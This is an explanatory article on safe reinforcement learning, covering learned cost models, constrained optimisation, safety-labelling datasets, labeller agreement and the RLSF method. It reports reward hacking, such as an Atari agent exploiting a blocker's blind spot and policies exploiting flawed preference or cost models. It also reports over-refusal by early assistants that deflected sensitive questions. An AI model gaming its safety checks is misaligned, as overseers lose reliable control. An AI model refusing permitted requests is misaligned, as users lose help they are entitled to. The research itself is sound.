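# Learning safety costs separately from task rewards, using human labels of unsafe behaviour

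## Rewards, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. When the system could also do harm, its designers can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, which leaves a single number to raise. Or they can keep a second number, the cost, which measures only harm, and train the system to earn as much reward as possible while the cost stays under a limit. Researchers in safe robot control generally take the second approach and define the cost by hand. In a newer version, a model learns the cost from people's judgements of what is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this version to language models.

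### A robot that should be fast and must not hit people

A robot that delivers parcels along city pavements is always in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes actions, such as turning or speeding up. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. A delivery run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way, and any stretch of that sequence is a segment. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

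For robot navigation, *ActSafe* (2024) suggests a reward equal to the negative distance to the destination, and a cost of 1 for every collision with an obstacle. Both are easy to compute because a machine can measure distance and collisions. Many tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

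### Learning a reward from comparisons

They learned the reward from people, using three processes that ran side by side. The policy acted in a simulator and produced trajectories. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and picked the better clip, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for training the policy further. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. Between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough to train policies for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games in the study. About an hour was enough for a backflip, which has no obvious hand-written reward.

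A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the picks to the scores. If the reward model gives items A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being picked, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88. For clips, R is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps. Christiano and colleagues compared this model with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual picks as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious.

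Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding five points to every item's score changes no prediction, so comparisons reveal only relative scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is harmless for a reward, since more is better, but awkward for a cost, because a limit needs a fixed point on the scale. Knowing that A is more harmful than B doesn't tell us whether either one is acceptable.

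For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and a trajectory is often just that one step. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps to keep training stable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one stage of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

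Most versions add a brake. A reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble those it learned from, and a policy under pressure to score well can drift away from them. The KL penalty charges for the drift:

total reward = R − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began, averaged over the trained policy's responses. The constant β scales the penalty and can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

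### Two qualities in one preference

Suppose someone compares two clips of the delivery robot. In one, it brushes past a child and reaches the door in two minutes. In the other, it waits for the child and takes four. The label records which clip the person picks, but not why. A reward model fitted to thousands of such labels will trade off minutes against near misses at some rate, but no one chose that rate, and it is hard to determine from the model.

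Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in language models. They collected judgements of each separately. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The first round of collection gave about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. A preference model (their term for a reward model) trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on the harm comparisons, and one trained only on harm did significantly worse than chance on helpfulness. A thorough answer about robbing a bank is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model that has learned only helpfulness will rank it above a safer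 answer.

Single preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data still did well on both, which Bai and colleagues suggest may come from first identifying the type of conversation. Larger models were also less sensitive to the balance of the data. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 per cent in their largest, with 52 billion. So the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness does not prove that a single reward model must fail, and it may affect the large models of 2026 even less.

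When Bai and colleagues trained policies on the combined score, many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score just by replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than giving a helpful answer. The data made this worse. Crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and almost none of a good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to adjusting the trade-off implicitly, by hand, until the behaviour looks right. A later method, *Constitutional AI*, produced a less evasive assistant and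 used no human labels for harm.

### A limit in place of a weight

The alternative is to write the two aims down separately. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost function added, or several, each with its own limit. With one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, so the limit binds the policy on average and does not promise anything about a particular run. This formulation goes back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the common standard for safe reinforcement learning and released a set of test environments, Safety Gym, built around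 it. By default the cost there is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then the average number of unsafe steps per run, and a limit of five means five.

A penalty weight does not directly specify how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the delivery robot can follow one of two policies. The hurried policy makes 6,000 deliveries a year and hits six people, while the careful one makes 5,000 and hits one. With a reward of one point per delivery and a penalty of *w* points per person hit, the careful policy scores higher only if *w* is above 200, so a designer who sets *w* to 300 gets the careful policy. If a better motor then raises the hurried policy to 8,000 deliveries and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 600, and the same penalty of 300 selects the hurried policy. A limit of one person hit per year selects the careful policy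 in both cases.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) makes the same case with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine (the Lagrange multiplier) until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues argue more formally that no calculation a designer could check before training gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

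Experiments support this, at least for coarse choices of weight. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25 per cent. With a fixed weight of 0.1 on torque, the swimming robot averaged 32.8 per cent, over the limit. On the simulated cheetah, the same weight brought torque down to about 14 per cent, but reward fell from roughly 2,990 without a penalty to just below zero. They tried only three non-zero weights, spaced very far apart, so a finer search might have found a good value for each robot, but each would have needed a separate search.

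A limit may not always be the right choice. The 3,000 extra deliveries may be worth a few more collisions, in which case a robot that responds to the better motor is making a sensible trade-off. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which further reductions in harm bring no useful gain, and that the limit marks this point. Their argument fits scuffed furniture better than injured people, since fewer injuries are better all the way to zero. The case for limits seems strongest where an outside standard already exists, such as a permitted accident rate, and weaker where the designer has to invent the number.

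Engineers' second reason for using constraints was to prevent harm during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a product by trial and error and could hurt people nearby while it is still learning. A fixed penalty may eventually produce a safe policy but allow many accidents during training. This reason is weaker for language models, since the responses they write in training normally don't reach users.

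### Why people may have to supply the cost

Programmers can write a cost when the harm can be measured physically. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026), for example, has costs for hitting obstacles, exceeding a set speed, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted area, each of which takes a line or two of code. But a pavement robot can also frighten a pedestrian or block a wheelchair ramp, and a bumper sensor would detect neither. A language model's output offers almost nothing physical to measure, so someone has to judge whether, for example, a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

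Early critics of constrained reinforcement learning argued that if badly written rewards are the root of the problem, adding a cost only moves the problem, because the cost can be badly written too. Ray and colleagues accepted that hand-written specifications fail, but replied that the methods for learning rewards from people would also work for costs. They also conjectured that learned costs would transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. For example, what a robot learns about assembling one product may be useless for the next, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. They had no experiment to support this conjecture, and OpenAI's announcement listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem.

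Learning the cost weakens the best argument for having a limit. Unlike a count of collisions, a cost model's output has no natural units. Its scale is a by-product of training, so a limit on it is meaningful only to the extent that the scale tracks real harm.

### Reward hacking and over-refusal

Any learned or hand-written score is a proxy for what people want, and training can raise the score without achieving what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, were the first to define it formally, as a policy optimised for an imperfect proxy doing poorly by the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they proved that, across all possible policies that choose actions with some randomness, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant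 and therefore useless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor if it is worse than that of an ordinary base policy. In its traffic example, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed block the motorway on-ramps. Motorway traffic flows freely and the average rises, but the cars waiting on the ramps do not move, and the overall result is worse than typical human driving by the true measure.

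Bai and colleagues saw a milder form of this in language models. They split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and graded it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model.

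An agent can also exploit a flawed cost function, keeping its cost low while behaving unsafely. A delivery robot with a collision sensor only on its front bumper can reverse into people and still record zero cost. A language model might phrase harmful advice in a way that its cost model scores as safe.

Over-refusal is a different fault, though the two often appear together. It means declining harmless requests because refusals score as safe, as happened with the assistants that referred mildly unhappy users to therapy. A low cost score for a refusal is correct, because the refusal is harmless. The fault lies in the balance between safety and helpfulness, which a separate reward for helpfulness is supposed to correct. Once the cost is under its limit, further caution brings no benefit, and an unhelpful reply still reduces the reward.

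The first question about separate cost models is whether, in practice, they balance usefulness and safety better than a single combined reward with equally well-tuned weights. The second is whether they are harder for the policy to hack. A model that judges only harm has a narrower task and may do it more reliably, but it also gives the policy a second imperfect score to exploit.

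## What people are asked to label as unsafe, and how far they agree

A cost model learns to reproduce its labellers' judgements, including their mistakes, and different kinds of label give it different information. Someone supervising the delivery robot, or a chatbot, could label unsafe behaviour in at least five ways.

| Label | What the person does | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Stops the robot just before it drives into a pedestrian | How bad this act was compared with others that the person stopped |
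| State mark | Marks one moment of a delivery as dangerous | Which earlier action led to the danger |
| Trajectory mark | Watches a whole delivery and marks it unsafe | Which moment made it unsafe |
| Harm ranking | Picks the more harmful of two deliveries, or of two chatbot replies | Whether either one was acceptable |
| Text mark | Marks a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe | How harmful an unsafe reply is |

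More precise labels tend to take more work. A person who marks whole trajectories gives one answer for hundreds of steps, and an algorithm must then infer which steps made the trajectory unsafe. A person who intervenes has to watch every step.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

A human overseer who intervenes can prevent harm as well as label it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. At each step, the overseer saw the current frame and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of its normal reward. "Catastrophic" meant anything the overseer considered unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner, and had no formal definition. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it may not hit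 anyone.

Two of the researchers oversaw training for about four hours per game, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. They recorded every state and proposed action, and whether they had blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate their decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, even if that meant blocking some safe actions. The Blocker resembles a learned cost function with only two values, but it blocks individual actions, whereas a cost limit caps the total cost.

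Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose which events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

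Agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked perfectly on agents it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, agents still died, but the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

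The researchers also tested a penalty without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to have been because an agent that had avoided the zone for long enough forgot what it had learned about it and had to make the mistake again. When the researchers switched off further learning, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. This is some evidence for keeping a safety check running after training, whatever form the penalty takes.

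Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Evidently, a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage when the agent can raise its score by exploiting them.

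Saunders and colleagues doubted that the method would scale, and gave a formula for the labour:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from, for a total of a little over four hours. The total was this low only because a new agent often causes catastrophes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, catastrophes dropped to about one in 100,000 observations, and at that rate labelling would have taken 110 days. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all. Among other remedies, Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early on,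 and calling the overseer only when an agent approaches unfamiliar territory.

### Labelling danger in a simulator

People can also label accidents that were only simulated. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) paid 20 contractors to explore a three-dimensional arena while avoiding its dangers, which took 160 person-hours and produced about 10 million frames. They trained a neural network on these frames to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions, then used the network as a simulator.

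Labelling the simulated runs took only another ten hours. A contractor watched short clips and used the mouse to draw a curve for each, rising towards 1 as the agent neared an apple (its goal) and falling below zero near danger. The curve scored the state in every frame by degree. After 500 clips of random behaviour, the researchers generated 200 more that the reward model rated as especially good or bad, so that the contractor could correct errors an agent might exploit. The finished agent tried out action sequences in the simulator and chose the one with the highest predicted reward.

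In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. The new method reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining ones were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the resulting agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three. In another version, the distance between two movable blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart and ignored the apples. Only the agents trained in the simulator did the task.

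Rahtz and colleagues also tried having people label states simply as "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. They blamed the "good" label, since only about ten of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. The result is therefore better evidence about using sparse labels for the task than about using them for danger.

The method learned a single reward from a curve the contractor drew for both apples and cliff edges, with no separate cost or limit for danger. That curve and a hand-written bonus of 100 points per apple determined how much danger an apple was worth. The experiment therefore shows that people can label danger well enough to prevent most accidents, but not whether their safety labels would have worked better on their own. Rahtz and colleagues wrote that a learned constraint would make "an invaluable comparison". They also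 pointed out that the method works best where danger is visible in advance. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is a harder case, because the situation is safe until the instant the robot lets go.

### A mark and two rankings for each reply

With text, the labeller can read a harmful reply without anyone acting on it, so there is no need for interventions and more time for careful judgement. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a two-stage scheme that Dai and colleagues then used for Safe RLHF. The two projects were related, and both groups were at Peking University.

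In the first stage, a labeller reads a question and its answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm. These include hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse, as well as controversial political topics and "non-violent unethical behaviour" such as lying. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The labeller judges the pair as a whole, so a pair with a dangerous question can still be labelled safe. In one example from the BeaverTails paper, the question is how to steal from a grocery shop, and the safer model replies that theft is illegal and has serious consequences.

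In the second stage, the labeller sees several answers to the same question, each with its safe or unsafe mark from the first stage, and ranks the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every answer marked safe must come above every answer marked unsafe.

The larger BeaverTails release has about 334,000 safety labels for question-answer pairs, and about 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers marked 55 per cent of the pairs unsafe. The share is high because the questions came from people trying to provoke bad answers.

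The mark gives the cost model a fixed point on its scale, which comparisons can't provide, and the harm ranking gives it degrees of harm on either side. Researchers who use the ranking alone can mistake harmful answers for safe ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted examples of safe answers to train on and took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same university. They had GPT-4o-mini check the answer in each pair that labellers had ranked as safer, and it judged 82.2 per cent of those answers unsafe. The labellers had made no mistake, because an answer can be harmful and still be the safer of the two.

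### What the agreement figures show

Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidate labellers and kept 70, all of whom had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90 per cent of the time. Early consultations showed that labellers could struggle with what the paper calls "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so the researchers wrote two guides with worked explanations. They then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels.

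The labellers agreed with each other on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements. When the researchers asked instead for one overall preference between answers, agreement was 61.65 per cent. The researchers' own agreement with the labellers also dropped, from at least 90 per cent to below 80 per cent. Dai and colleagues present the higher agreement as an advantage of asking about helpfulness and safety separately.

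Raw percentages flatter the labellers, because two people who guess between two options will agree half the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The values below are approximate and are based on chance agreement of 50 per cent for a choice between two answers and 51 per cent for the BeaverTails safety label, given the share of pairs labelled unsafe.

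| Source | Judgement | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues | Safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues | One overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe mark | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Helpfulness ranking | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 0.22 |

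Separate questions are plausibly easier to answer, because a labeller comparing a clear but dangerous answer with a polite refusal no longer has to weigh clarity against danger. But agreement was only five to seven percentage points higher, and the BeaverTails figures weaken the case further. Labellers there also answered separate questions, yet they agreed only about as often as Dai and colleagues' labellers did on the single overall preference. Other differences between the two projects, such as the answers shown to labellers or the training labellers received, seem to matter about as much as separating the questions.

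People agree far more on whether an answer is unsafe than on which of two answers is worse. The 66.53 per cent from Dai and colleagues probably refers to rankings, because it is far below the BeaverTails figure for safe/unsafe labels. The gap is likely partly because many comparisons pair two harmless answers, or two similarly harmful ones, which are hard to rank. So the evidence for the zero point of a learned cost is probably stronger than the evidence for smaller differences in cost around it.

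Agreement also doesn't make a label correct. These labellers had all passed a test of how well their labels matched the researchers' and worked from the researchers' guides, so their agreement partly measures how well they had learned one team's definition of harm. Nor does it directly show whether separate labels produce a better policy, which only training experiments can establish.

### Whose idea of harm?

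Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails labellers came from similar cultural backgrounds and may represent a narrow range of opinion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, tried to measure how much raters' backgrounds affect their judgements. They recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across ethnic groups, age groups and genders, who all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, which left 104 opinions on each conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

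A safety expert also judged every conversation, and the expert's verdict differed from the majority's in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse. A cost model trained on the majority's verdicts would therefore treat as safe much that the experts considered unsafe. Neither side is clearly right, since the experts were in-house staff who define the rating guidelines, and their verdicts reflect a company's policy as well as their experience. Levels of agreement also varied between ethnic groups, though which group agreed most depended on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness and badly designed questions.

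A rater's background seems to predict little by itself. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Personal traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 27.3 per cent for features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child. Li and colleagues point out that this comparison is somewhat biased against personal traits, because most of the variation in their data was between requests. Predictions improved significantly when they fitted models to individual raters' judgements.

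People disagreed most about requests of middling to high harmfulness and agreed more about clearly benign ones. A cost limit has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and that line presumably runs through the middle of the scale, so the labels are least dependable where they matter most for setting the limit. Hiring more labellers would give a better estimate of average opinion, but someone would still have to decide whether average opinion is the right standard.

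### Degrees of severity

A safe/unsafe label doesn't distinguish a rude remark from a plan for releasing a virus. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequel to the BeaverTails dataset that adds three levels of severity and expands the categories of harm to 19. Minor harm is slight, and the people affected can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm can injure or even kill individuals and calls for professional or government help. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. The levels depend mostly on the scale of the harm, so helping someone commit a single murder would normally count as moderate.

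The levels also contain political judgements. The dataset's examples of moderate harm include "undermining government credibility" and organising a medium-sized protest without permission. Many people would consider both legitimate, and a cost model trained on such labels would learn to penalise them.

Severity is harder for a model to learn than whether a pair is safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on the dataset separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93 per cent accuracy, but it correctly identified only 64 per cent of the severe cases and 47 per cent of the minor ones. The researchers used the severity levels for this classifier, which is meant for filtering conversations, while their cost model still learned from safety marks and rankings. For this team's labels, at least, the cost model's scores crossed zero at about the point where people's safety grades passed from unsafe to safe,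 as intended.

### Models as labellers

Ji and colleagues combined human and AI labelling in PKU-SafeRLHF and say this made the labels much more consistent. As of 2026, researchers often use a language model as the main judge of safety and recruit people only to check a sample of its verdicts.

On simple labels, model judges agree with people about as well as a second person would. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, used six people to check 90 verdicts on whether a response broke a particular rule. Two people agreed 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76), and the model agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71). *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports similar results for 80 examples, with model judges agreeing with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, both on the unsafe label and on a five-point severity scale.

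Agreement is a little weaker in less familiar settings. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 outputs, balanced across South Asian languages, and the average kappa was 0.64. The paper attributes many of the differences to borderline cases, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". But giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, so most of the disagreement must have another source. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model matched 86.4 per cent of some 7,800 human labels for hate speech. Of its 1,066 errors, 270 were hate speech that it judged harmless.

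Model judges largely solve the labour problem that Saunders and colleagues identified, since a model can check 100 million frames or replies without anyone watching, but they don't solve the problem of the Road Runner agent. When several people label the same item, their different mistakes partly cancel out. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them. High agreement on a fixed sample offers little protection, because the Blocker had also done well on held-out frames before it replaced its human overseers.

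## Learning the cost of each step in control tasks

A label on a whole delivery run doesn't show which steps were dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian, which most of the experiments below use for training, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier as training proceeds. It needs a cost for each step so that it can discourage the dangerous actions without discouraging the robot's other actions. Researchers call the problem of finding the responsible steps credit assignment. It hardly arises for a chatbot's reply, which usually counts as a single action.

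Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. The designer supplies the reward and the cost limit, and RLSF learns a cost function that gives each step a cost of 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). An evaluator sees a whole run, then labels consecutive segments of it, which can be as short as one step or as long as the entire run. The evaluator must mark a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because people tend to be less consistent when they count unsafe moments or go by an overall impression.

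### A product that collapses

Suppose a neural network estimates the probability that each step is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so the probability for the segment is a product:

P(segment safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A product of many numbers below one shrinks quickly, which is a problem for the natural approach of adjusting the network until these products fit the labels. If the network gives every step a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the product for a segment of 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. For 500 steps, the length of a whole run in some of the test tasks, it is about seven in a trillion.

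At that point the network predicts "unsafe" for every long segment, whatever happened in it. Training on a segment labelled unsafe then barely changes the network, because the prediction already matches the label, but a segment labelled safe produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train a network this way, the corrections quickly either exploded or vanished.

### Copying the segment's label to each step

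They solved this by giving every step the label of its segment and training the network to classify single steps. This replaced the probability that at least one step was unsafe, 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ, with the probability that all of them were, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The replacement describes most unsafe runs poorly, but the resulting "surrogate" loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original. Only harmless steps can get the wrong label, because an unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe. A harmless step gets "safe" from some segments and "unsafe" from others.

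Given these conflicting labels, the best estimate for any combination of state and action is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments:

p(safe) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

Here d_g is how often it appears in segments labelled safe, and d_b is how often it appears in those labelled unsafe. RLSF sets the cost to 1 when this share is below one half.

Imagine a quiet stretch of pavement that leads to a busy crossing, where the half-trained delivery robot often cuts in front of people. The counts might look like this:

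| What the robot does | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | p(safe) | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls along the quiet pavement | 30 | 50 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| Cuts in front of a pedestrian | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits at the kerb | 45 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Rolling along the pavement harms no one, but it gets a cost of 1 because unsafe behaviour tends to follow. If the robot improves and completes 25 more safe runs along the same route, the share of safe runs rises to 55 out of 105, just over half, and the cost returns to 0.

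That correction depends on the robot still using the pavement. A robot that incurs a cost there will tend to go another way, so it gathers no new evidence. Chirra and colleagues point out that a policy keeps visiting states it wrongly treats as safe, and the feedback it gets there corrects the mistake. They suspect that this asymmetry helps explain why their policies became too cautious when the network learned only from recent feedback. Shorter segments reduce the problem, and with one-step segments it disappears.

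### Why the errors should be cautious

An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its d_g is zero and its cost is always 1. The only possible mistake is to assign a cost to a safe step. A policy's learned cost is therefore at least as high as its true cost, so any policy that keeps its learned cost within the limit also keeps its true cost within it. However, the robot earns less reward because it avoids some places unnecessarily.

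This proof assumes that the labels are correct, that every state has appeared in the labelled data and that the network has found the exact solution. Random labelling errors may do little harm. If the evaluator overlooks four of the 40 incidents with pedestrians, p(safe) for cutting in is 0.1, and the cost is still 1. A blind spot is more serious. If the camera hides anyone approaching from the left and the evaluator labels 30 of the 40 segments as safe, p(safe) rises to 0.75 and the cost falls to 0. The other two assumptions are also doubtful in practice, since a neural network has to estimate the cost of states missing from the labelled data, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

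The method is sometimes too cautious, so Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the cost limit slightly. This improved results on the task they tested, in which a simulated car circles inside a boundary. But nobody can know in advance how much the method overestimates the cost, and if the limit is raised by more than that amount, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Choosing which runs to label

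A policy in training produces far more runs than anyone would want to watch, so RLSF sends the evaluator only those with enough unfamiliar states. A hash function turns each state into a string of pluses and minuses, usually giving similar states the same string, and the program records which strings have appeared in labelled runs. A run goes to the evaluator if it contains at least a set number of new strings. The reasoning is that the network is most likely to be wrong about states it wasn't trained on, and a changing policy keeps reaching new ones. As the policy stabilises, it reaches fewer new states, so the number of requests falls without a planned schedule.

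In one comparison, the novelty rule generated about 1,950 queries, and Chirra and colleagues allowed the alternatives 2,000. Among the alternatives, choosing the runs the network was least certain about worked better than choosing at random, and making more queries early worked better than spreading them evenly. The novelty rule outperformed every combination of these, though each result is an average over only three training runs.

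A rule like this might have caught the Road Runner agent that learned to wait for the Coyote in an unfamiliar corner of the screen. It is less likely to catch a labelling mistake in a familiar situation, because nobody checks those situations again. The rule also ignores actions, because counting them made performance worse. If a robot starts accelerating at a kerb where it used to stop, people will check its behaviour only if this takes it somewhere new.

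### How close a learned cost comes to the real one

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three simulated driving scenarios. On seven of the 11, its average reward was roughly 80 per cent or more of what PPO-Lagrangian got in its best run with the true cost. This is a good result, because it compares an average with a best run. RLSF's costs mostly stayed near or below the limits. In one task, where a car drives to a goal among obstacles, its average cost was 41.25 against a limit of 40, but the best run with the true cost also slightly exceeded the limit, at 41.67. RLSF did worst at pushing a box past obstacles, where its reward was about half of PPO-Lagrangian's or less. In the driving scenarios, its safety was comparable to that of agents trained with the true cost.

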